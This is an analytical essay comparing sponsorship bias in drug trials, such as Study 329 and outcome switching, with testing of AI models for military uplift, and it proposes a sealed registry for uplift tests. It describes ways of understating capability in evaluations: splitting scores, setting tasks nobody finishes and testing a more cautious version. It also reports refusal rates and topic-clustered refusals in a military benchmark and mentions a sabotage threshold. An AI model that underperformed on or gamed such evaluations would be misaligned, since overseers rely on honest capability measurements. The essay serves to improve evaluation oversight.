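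The improvement was uneven. For two of the drugs, every trial was published with its true result. For vilazodone, the company published its two positive trials and none of its five negative ones. Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only as a single combined analysis, which handled dropouts differently and reported a significant benefit. The 2022 team found that combining the two trials by the original method would not have shown a significant benefit.

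Both studies looked only at benefit. For harms, the interests of companies and journals may conflict. A journal might welcome a paper showing that a popular drug is dangerous, while the drug's maker would not want it published. Turner and colleagues mention earlier reports of selective publication on the safety of Vioxx and of antidepressants in children. An AI developer reporting on its model's safety would likewise welcome a null result, whereas antidepressant makers tended to leave out null results about benefit.

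### Describing harms so that they disappear

A trial can record a harm and still leave readers unaware of it. Study 329 is the most thoroughly documented example. SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran it at 12 psychiatric centres in North America between 1994 and 1998. Doctors randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine or placebo. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and his co-authors reported that paroxetine, which GSK sold as Paxil, was safe and effective for this age group.

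Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial's data in *Restoring Study 329* and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for adolescents with major depression. Their work was part of a project in which independent researchers publish accurate accounts of trials that companies have misreported or left unpublished, if the companies do not do so themselves. On the trial's main depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Chance could easily explain paroxetine's 1.6-point advantage over placebo, and the company's own plan had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

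Le Noury and colleagues also worked out how the 2001 paper had found a benefit. The trial's plan named two primary and six secondary outcomes. The company's internal report covered 28 outcomes, compared each of the two drugs with placebo, and handled missing data in two ways, which makes 112 comparisons. If neither drug worked, an average of five or six of these would still have been significant by chance, some in a drug's favour and some against. The only significant outcomes in the 2001 paper were four that were not in the plan. According to the internal report, the company had added them about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury's team repeatedly asked GSK for a document confirming this and never received one.

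The harms were harder to find because the results depended on how the company had labelled them. The plan did not specify a coding dictionary, the list of standard terms under which researchers file side effects. The 2015 team went back to the original case forms for about a third of the patients. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, an article on access to trial data, they concluded that the company had mislabelled some events, such as using "mood lability" for what they considered suicidal behaviour or thinking. After their recoding, the paroxetine group showed a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

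The headings under which a trial records side effects can determine whether a harm appears statistically significant. Suppose ten of 90 patients on a drug have suicidal episodes, and one of 90 on placebo does. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100. Splitting the same events among three headings could give counts of four against one, three against none and three against none. None of these differences would be statistically significant, even though the table still includes every patient. The graders of an uplift test could obscure a dangerous capability in the same way, by scoring it as a dozen separate skills and reporting no significant difference on any of them.

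The reanalysis has its own declared conflicts of interest. One of its authors, David Healy, has been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm paid another, Jon Jureidini, for expert analysis in a class action over Study 329. These conflicts don't weaken the finding on benefit, because the team used the company's own endpoints and planned methods. The finding on harms involved more judgement, so a reader might reasonably give it somewhat less weight. The team put its data tables and code online so that others could check them. Ten of the original authors replied in January 2016, and Healy reproduced their response on his website.

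Study 329 comes closer to fraud than anything else described here, though GSK disputes that it was fraudulent. The company told the 2015 team that the 2001 paper reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and was not false or misleading. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft with limited input from the named authors, who have denied that the 2001 paper was ghostwritten. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US civil and criminal charges, including charges that it unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped prepare and distribute a misleading article, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

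The Study 329 paper is still in print. The journal attached its first warning in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to have the article withdrawn. A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the lawyer had no standing, and the journal's review was still open when Retraction Watch covered the ruling in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The lawyer has since sued again to make the publisher put a corrective notice on the article, according to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*. Such trials still affect research on adolescents. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much older trials with serious data problems influence current estimates of which drugs work.

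### Who holds the data

The sponsor often decides what happens to the data after the trial ends. In 58 of the 82 antibody trials that Ornelas and colleagues studied, the company held the rights to the data and to publication. In 22 it did not, and in two the rights were unclear. Where the company held the rights, 81 percent of papers had conclusions favourable to the drug, compared with 64 percent where it did not. The risk ratio was 1.27, but with only 22 trials in the smaller group, the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 1.79, so the difference was not statistically significant.

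Only 26 percent of papers from trials where the company held the rights mentioned whether more research was needed, compared with 68 percent of the others, a ratio of 0.38 (0.23 to 0.64). The difference remains significant after correction for the ten comparisons in the study. However, the researchers used a convenience sample of recent papers, and companies may keep the rights more often in large final trials, where there is less left to find out. The researchers do not claim that funding caused the difference.

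A study's conclusions can favour its sponsor even when its results barely do. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* (Veroniki, Wong and colleagues, 2023) examined network meta-analyses, which combine many trials to rank several treatments, including treatments that no one has tested against each other directly. Of 136 such studies with industry funding, 92 percent recommended the funder's own drug. The team then matched 25 industry-funded analyses with 25 others on the same drug, disease and outcome. All 25 industry-funded analyses reached a positive conclusion, compared with 20 of the others. The industry-funded analyses reported a larger benefit in 11 of the 18 pairs the team could compare, but the differences were not significant. More than half of the 136 industry-funded studies did not report checking the underlying trials for bias, compared with 28 percent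 of publicly funded ones.

A company that controls the data also controls whether anyone can recheck a finding of no harm. A reader who doubts a claimed benefit can run another trial, and companies with competing drugs have a reason to pay for one. Finding a miscoded harm requires the original case forms. Turner's team could compare journal articles with the full trial results only because the FDA had its own copy. Le Noury's team had to negotiate with GSK, which eventually posted about 77,000 pages of anonymised case forms on a website that only approved users could enter. Anyone rechecking a developer's uplift test would need the equivalent of those forms, which are the participants' conversations with the model and the graders' individual scores. For a military task, the developer or its government customer may have good security reasons to withhold them.

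## How is military uplift tested today, and who pays for it?

The clearest public example of a controlled uplift trial comes from a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. The trial involved no soldiers or weapons engineers, but a military version would need the same components and probably run into the same problems.

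### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques involved. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks, with low-risk materials, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The team gave them goals and an inventory of supplies but no instructions.

An independent statistician used a program to assign the participants at random. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, including search engines, textbooks and videos. The other 77 had the same access plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned to a group, so the training could not account for a difference between the groups.

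To keep AI away from the control group, the team blocked AI tools on the participants' laptops and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 still said later that they had occasionally used AI to study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants knew which group they were in, but the graders did not, because they received the samples from both groups mixed together and labelled only with code names.

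The primary endpoint was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is a null result. With only nine successes in total, two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Because there were so few successes, the team added an analysis that was not in the original plan. It pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit best, but they are also consistent with no benefit, a small hindrance, or success being about two and a half times as likely.

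Other results also tended to favor the AI group. On one of the five tasks, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Those 21 results are not independent, because the same people contributed to every step and an early lead carries over to later ones.

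Hong and colleagues reported the planned endpoint first and labelled the pooled estimate post hoc, so readers can tell which result carries more weight.

### What 76 people in a group can detect

Suppose that 5 percent of beginners can do a dangerous task unaided and that a model raises this to 10 percent. The sample-size formula used earlier for rare side effects shows how many people a study needs to detect the change. The term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing it by the squared difference, 0.05² = 0.0025, gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430 people in each group.

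With 76 in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1375 ÷ 76), or about 0.043. A true gap of 0.05 is 1.18 standard errors, but the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual significance test. A trial of this size would therefore detect a real doubling only about 22 percent of the time.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and has a lower threshold for significance. With that test, the chance of detection rises to about 32 percent at best. Their own calculation, based on the success rate they observed, gives a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

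The team sized the trial using pilot work, which suggested that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. With 75 people per group, it would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. The control group's actual completion rate was about a third of what the team expected. Outside experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated completion, predicting 12 and 27 percent.

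A task that hardly anyone can finish has the same effect on the result whether the developer chose it by mistake or on purpose. A developer that wanted a reassuring null result could set such a task, and outsiders would struggle to prove intent. In a military test, the developer could guard against this by running the exercise on a control group first and making the task easier if almost everyone fails. It could also enrol 860 people, but few funders would pay for eight weeks of supervised work by that many.

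The trial still ruled out a fivefold gain, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying level, but it did not rule out a doubling. The upper limit of both its intervals was 2.62.

The participants used mid-2025 models, so a null result does not carry over to the stronger models that developers have released since. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a worst-case estimate.

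### Who paid for it

The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, so companies whose models were tested indirectly paid for part of it.

The researchers, most of whom worked at the research organisation Active Site, kept control of the design. The funders advised on parts of it but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on an advisory board, which also weighed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations, and declare no competing interests.

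The nearest equivalent in drug research is a company that gives a university a grant and has no control over the trial. The advisory board is the weak point, because much of the sponsorship bias in medicine comes from trials that are never published. A funder's representative should not help decide whether to publish research on biological weapons, even though caution about publishing it is justified. In this case, the board approved a paper whose post-hoc estimate is less favorable to developers than its main result.

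### What the developers' own rules cover

Developers and their funders have put effort into biology partly because developers' safety frameworks contain thresholds for it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have no comparable thresholds for conventional military work, such as designing a missile, choosing targets or planning an offensive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses one of them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons of this type, and the other if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Another threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them.

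The remaining threshold comes closest to military uplift. It applies to AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic names four such fields, including weapons development. "For now", however, it evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds that field easier to assess. The threshold therefore does not yet commit Anthropic to testing whether a model could greatly accelerate weapons development.

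Even a test of weapons development would miss most military uplift, because a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace or transform whole research teams. A model that helps a staff officer write a better plan in half the time would fall far below that threshold.

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* also lists research categories, which the company studies but does not yet track. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons but not conventional weapons. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May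 as the foundation of how it manages its most serious risks, but has since begun to revise it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving conventional weapons out. The frameworks address catastrophes that a few people could cause with a model's help, and a few people without tanks could not carry out an armoured offensive, however good their plan. The criterion of novelty probably also counts against including conventional weapons, because artillery and air strikes already kill many people without AI. Governments also have their own rules for how their armies choose weapons and targets. The case is weaker for a state or armed group that has the equipment but lacks planners or engineers, since a model might supply the missing expertise.

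Neither framework therefore requires a controlled test of conventional military uplift. A developer may still have run or published one. A company can test more than its framework requires, a test for a defence customer may be classified, and Google, Meta and xAI have frameworks of their own.

Developers limit how customers may use their models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published national security principles in July 2026 and said that its contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions. These limits do not show how much better customers perform with the model. Finding that out requires comparing their performance with and without it.

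### Benchmarks have no control group

University researchers have begun to test language models on military problems, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a model answers by itself for a score.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to turn passages from the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. In one question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians, and the model has to pick the correct legal constraint from three options. Average scores for the 21 models tested ranged from 81 to 95 percent, while guessing would score about 33 percent.

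*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models what to do in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three military law experts wrote the scoring rules, and three AI models applied them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for decision quality in open terrain and 0.80 in cities. It complied with the laws of war 92 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the weakest small model.

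There are two reasons for some caution about these scores. The three AI judges were among the nine models tested, so each helped grade its own answers. Li and colleagues also report testing every model in January and February 2026, but OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5.4 Pro, in March, so either the dates or the model's name must be wrong.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) puts three models in the role of governments in 90 simulated crises and counts how often they choose to strike civilian objects. The share of simulations in which a model did so ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept and does not claim that it predicts how models adapted for military use would behave.

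All three studies usefully test whether a model knows the law and keeps to it. None of them measures uplift, because they have no human participants and so no control group. If a model answers 95 percent of questions on military law correctly, its uplift still depends on how well officers do without it and how they use it. If officers with only the manual would get 94 percent, the model can add almost nothing. If they would get 60 percent and officers with the model get 90, the risk ratio is 1.5. If officers distrust the model and overrule it, they may do no better than with the manual alone.

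Hong and colleagues' results suggest that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to uplift. They chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, including some on which frontier models outscore experts, yet the beginners who used these models were no more likely to finish the core tasks. Scores might also understate uplift, since a model with a mediocre score could still help a great deal if it catches the mistakes that tired people make.

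A research team could turn WARBENCH into an uplift test without writing a new scenario. The team would give the same 136 problems to staff officers, randomly choose which officers may use the model, and have graders score the answers without knowing who had used it. The main expense would be the officers' time, and armed forces control access to them. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) judges the models' ability to summarise and draft text to be the most directly useful to armed forces, but it bases this on conversations with a chatbot and a review of commercial cloud services, not on measurements of anyone's work.

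### What the Pentagon pays developers to do

The US Department of Defense has the officers and the money to test models for military uplift. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The stated purpose was to develop AI agents, which carry out sequences of tasks, for a range of military missions.

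The announcement contained little detail. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Under the agreements, the companies build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work covers logistics, intelligence and what the documents call warfighting.

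In most drug trials, the maker pays for the test and hopes that customers believe the results. The Pentagon instead pays the AI companies, whose staff work alongside its own. The agreements provide for joint exercises, training sessions and briefings. The companies brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and comment on its AI strategy. In return, they may receive briefings on military operations and plans, and sets of test problems based on the department's own uses.

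A developer that has the test problems can use them to improve its model. This is partly intended, since the contracts aim to refine the models repeatedly for military work. But if the Pentagon later scores the model on the same problems, the score will overstate how well it handles new ones. The Pentagon could avoid this by withholding some problems from all developers, but The Intercept's account does not indicate whether it does.

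An army that buys a planning tool also has some protection that patients lack. It can see within months whether its planners use the tool, and it has no reason to want flattering results about one it will depend on in war. This should discourage developers from exaggerating the tool's everyday usefulness. It will do much less to reveal rare failures, just as years of ordinary prescribing can fail to reveal a rare side effect.

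The agreements also require the companies to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers their future models may pose. According to the contracts, the companies have advanced skills in such forecasting, and their help will let the department "avoid strategic surprise". This is plausible up to a point, because a developer knows more than anyone else about its next model, as a drug company does about its drug.

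Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. In her view, developers' forecasts have offered little evidence and have focused on risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer independent assessment.

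If Khlaaf is right, biased risk forecasts can exaggerate danger as well as understate it. A developer wants the public to believe that its own model is safe to release. It may also want the Pentagon to believe that rival countries will soon have dangerous models, because that is an argument for buying more from the developer. Drug companies do something similar when they describe an illness as more common or more serious than doctors had thought. The released documents include no completed forecasts, so outsiders cannot yet check whether they exaggerate the danger.

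A developer that sells to armed forces can therefore gain from either result of an uplift test. A null result helps it stay below a capability threshold and avoid the safeguards or delays that would follow, and a positive result helps it sell the model. The parallel with medicine therefore includes both efficacy trials and harms trials, though the evidence of sponsorship bias in harms trials is thin. The two interests can also coincide. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026, and rated it "Critical" under its own framework. The rating is a warning, but customers who want to find security flaws may also see it as a reason to buy the model. For conventional military tasks, Anthropic and OpenAI have no threshold to avoid, so the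 stronger incentive at present is to report that the model helps.

The Pentagon later added items to the agreements, and the government redacted their descriptions. Anthropic refused to sign a later expansion without contractual bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed. OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 covers classified networks and places company engineers with military units. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section.

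### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One version of OpenAI's contract requires the company to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the document defines mission models as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely decline requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused the outlet's request to rank targets for drone strikes.

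OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. Its spokesperson said that the Department of Defense proposed the wording in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

The Intercept has reasons to doubt this account. It had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number. The government's lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the outlet contacted OpenAI. He later said that the document was not the final version. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has supplied the version they say is correct.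 The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to this in writing, though the documents could settle the question if the government released them. The agreement of 27 February keeps the heading about testing and refining mission models, but the text beneath it is blacked out. The earlier version does not specify which national security problems the models would be tested on, so there is no way to tell whether the tests include a control group.

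Researchers disagree about how to score a refusal, which affects the measurement of uplift because a model that refuses a request gives no help with it. Johns and colleagues count every refusal in *ARMOR 2025* as a failure, because all their questions concern lawful conduct. A safety team testing for misuse would usually count a refusal of a dangerous request as a success. Li and colleagues report refusals separately, and found that GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1 percent.

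Refusals at these rates would hide little uplift if they were spread evenly. If the model in the earlier example refused to help 18.4 percent of the military planners who had it, and those planners did only as well as the control group, the success rate with the model would fall from 30 to about 28 percent, and the risk ratio from 1.5 to about 1.4.

Refusals cluster by topic. In WARBENCH, the three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet states. If a developer tested its public model on a topic where it always refuses, the test would find no uplift. A military customer with a version that refuses less would get a different result from the same underlying model. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off the safety filters for everyone in the AI group. A developer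 that wants to know how much uplift its military customers get would have to test the version they use.

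## Does registering trials in advance reduce the bias, and could uplift tests be registered?

Registration is medicine's main safeguard against sponsors who leave trials unreported or change the endpoint afterwards. Before a trial starts, the sponsor enters its plan in a public database that records the date and keeps earlier versions of the entry. Anyone can then find out which other trials of a drug exist and check whether a journal article reports the outcome the sponsor chose at the start.

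### What sponsors must deposit, and when

An entry in ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, must state the study's purpose, design, recruitment status, eligibility criteria, locations, and primary and secondary outcomes (Kaplan and Irvin 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). An entry for a blood pressure drug might name the change in pressure after 12 weeks as the primary outcome. If the published article reports the change after six weeks instead, readers can see that the outcome changed and ask why.

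A 1997 law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, and required registration for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. From 2005, the leading journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before the first participant enrolled (*Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*). A company that skipped registration would lose the journal article that its sales staff show to doctors.

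A 2007 law required sponsors to put results in the registry as well as plans, at first only for trials of products the FDA had already approved for some use. Sponsors could register up to 21 days after the first participant enrolled, a looser deadline than the journals set. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the FDA could not enforce the law until a 2016 rule allowed it to fine sponsors. That rule took effect in January 2017 and also required results for trials of unapproved products. Results are due 12 months after researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the law also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

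### Fewer trials found a benefit

Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the newer trials and none of the older ones had been registered before publication.

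Twelve of the 25 newer trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have claimed success, close to the older group's 57 percent.

This is good evidence that researchers used to choose their outcomes after seeing the data, but only indirect evidence about sponsorship bias, because the trials were publicly funded. Companies contributed money or free medicines to 23 of the 25 newer trials. Before 2000, journals often did not require researchers to disclose such support, so nobody can compare company support across the two periods. Kaplan and Irvin warn that their conclusions may not apply to trials that companies sponsor.

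Other things changed around 2000 as well. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. Researchers outside the institute had proposed most of the older trials, whereas the institute took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the newer ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as tougher comparisons, since 64 percent of the newer trials used a placebo, compared with 60 percent of the older ones. But registration and publication date coincide exactly in their sample, so they cannot separate their effects, and they do not claim that registration caused the fall.

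The type of outcome also changed, although Kaplan and Irvin do not discuss this at length. Going by their list, about 16 of the 30 older trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths. Only four of the 25 newer trials did. This does not explain the whole fall in the share of trials finding a benefit, because among those that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, seven of 14 older trials found a benefit, compared with one of 21 newer ones.

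The rates of 57 percent and 8 percent may both be atypical of large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covered 120 very large trials in many fields of medicine, and 33 of them (28 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

Oostrom's study of psychiatric trials provides more direct evidence about the effect of company funding. The sponsorship effect she measured shrank as registration requirements came into force. That fits her view that unpublished trials cause most of the effect, and Turner and colleagues found a similar decline in selective publication for newer antidepressants. Both findings rely on comparisons over time, so they have the same weakness as the evidence from the heart trials. Registration probably reduces the bias, but nobody has isolated how much of the improvement it caused.

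### Someone has to compare the article with the plan

For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The journals had all endorsed CONSORT, guidelines that require researchers to report every planned outcome and explain any change. For each trial, the team found the outcomes in the original protocol or registry entry and then searched the article for them.

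Fifty-eight of the 67 articles departed from the plan without saying so. Overall, the 67 articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 unplanned outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of more than five per trial. The team counted declared changes as correct, since researchers often have good reasons to change a plan.

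The figure of 58 may overstate the problem, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to be counted. Thirteen trials left out at least one planned primary outcome, which is more serious. The team did not test whether the changes favoured the treatment. They cite an earlier review of 27 similar studies, eight of which examined this and found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

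Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. One journal said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. Registration made the changes detectable, but the journals that had required it were often unwilling to correct the articles.

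Sponsors also often fail to report results on time. DeVito and colleagues (2020) found that fewer than half of the trials due to report under the 2007 law met the one-year deadline. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period*, looked at 12,240 cancer trials in the registry that had finished or stopped early. Only 61 percent had reported results in the registry or in a journal. The share that reported within two years rose from 5 percent of trials that ended in or before 2007 to 39 percent of those that ended in 2017.

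Universities have a poor record too. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covered 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64 percent of them in advance and posted results in the registry for 46 percent. Some of this is legal, because US law covers only some trials. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials in the American registry that had gone more than 13 months without results being posted, and the US law applied to only four of those trials.

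The FDA has been slow to use its powers. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

An uplift registry would therefore need a person whose job is to compare each report with its plan, and some penalty for developers who do not report. The checking would be manageable, because Goldacre's team spent between one and seven hours on each trial, and there are far fewer uplift tests than drug trials.

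### What an uplift registration would fix

A developer that registered an uplift test would have to decide in advance on the choices that can raise or lower the result. The entries for the planners' test described earlier might look like this, with invented details.

| Item | Example entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and safety filters that the military customer will use | Testing a weaker or more cautious version |
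| Elicitation budget | 200 staff hours spent on prompts and tools, and a four-hour course for each planner | Stopping work once the model starts to look dangerous |
| Tasks | Four planning exercises, with the grading rules | Dropping the exercises on which the model helped most |
| Control group | The same course, manuals and web search, with AI tools blocked | Giving the control group better tools to shrink the gap |
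| Primary endpoint | Share of planners whose plan meets the standard | Choosing the most convenient of many scores |
| Threshold | The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the uplift ratio lies below 2 | Moving the threshold after seeing the result |
| Reporting date | Six months after the last session, or the day of the model's release if that is earlier | Withholding an unwelcome result |

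The threshold entry removes the advantage of a small test, because the developer has to show that a doubling is unlikely. Suppose that 20 percent of planners succeed unaided and that the model makes no difference. With 100 planners in each group, the confidence interval for the ratio of success rates would fall entirely below 2 only about 70 percent of the time. With 220 in each group, it would do so about 95 percent of the time, so a developer that believed its model was harmless would want the larger test. A model that doubled the success rate would pass about one time in 40 at either size.

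Kaur shows how to do a similar calculation for tests with no human participants. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of dangerous prompts or to half a percent. If the model answers none of 458 prompts harmfully, the odds of the higher rate fall to a tenth of what they were. If the two rates are ten times lower, the same reduction takes about 4,600 prompts. A developer can work this out before testing, so it could register the number of prompts and the strongest conclusion that finding no harmful answers would justify.

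Registration cannot ensure that a developer makes good choices. A developer could register an exercise that nobody can finish, and the test would find no uplift even though it followed the registered plan. But the plan would be on record before the result, so an outside expert could object in time to change the exercise. As in medicine, the developer should be able to amend its plan if it dates and explains the change. It would need to do so often, because companies update their models far more often than drug makers change a molecule.

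Drug companies also register trials because journal editors can refuse to publish unregistered ones. AI developers don't face that pressure because they publish test results on their own websites. A defence ministry could partly replace it by ignoring any unregistered test that a developer cites in a sales presentation. That would do little for safety reports, where the developer wants the public to accept a finding of no uplift and the ministry may not care. For those reports, a legislature would probably have to require registration.

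### A sealed plan with a public entry

Registering a military test could reveal which operations an army is preparing for or which weapons problems a model can solve. Medicine has a precedent for keeping a registration secret temporarily. Under the 2007 law, if a trial tests a medical device that the FDA has never approved or cleared, the registry accepts the trial's plan but does not publish it until the FDA approves or clears the device. This helps keep competitors from learning what the manufacturer is developing.

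The device rule has a weakness that a military version should avoid. If the FDA never clears the device, the trial's plan can remain unpublished, and outsiders may not learn that the trial took place. Registration should reveal trials of unsuccessful devices in particular.

A sealed uplift registry would disclose that each test exists but keep its content secret. The developer would give the full plan to a custodian, probably a government body because its staff would need security clearances. The public entry would show the developer's name, the date, a broad subject such as "operational planning", and the date results are due. It would also show a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter would produce a different hash, so anyone who later obtained the plan could confirm that it was the original.

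When the results arrived, the custodian would compare them with the plan and publish a short statement on whether they came on time, whether the developer had reported its registered endpoint, and whether it had changed anything after registration. If the government agreed, the custodian would also disclose whether the model had crossed the threshold. Goldacre's team did roughly the same for drug trials, except that here readers would have to trust the custodian's comparison.

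Deciding when to unseal the plan is harder than for medical devices, because AI models do not go through a clearance that could trigger the release. The custodian could release a plan after a fixed period or when the developer retires the model. Some military plans would still be too sensitive to release, and for those the public might only ever see the custodian's statement. Even the short public entry would reveal a little, although developers and the Pentagon already announce their contracts with each other.

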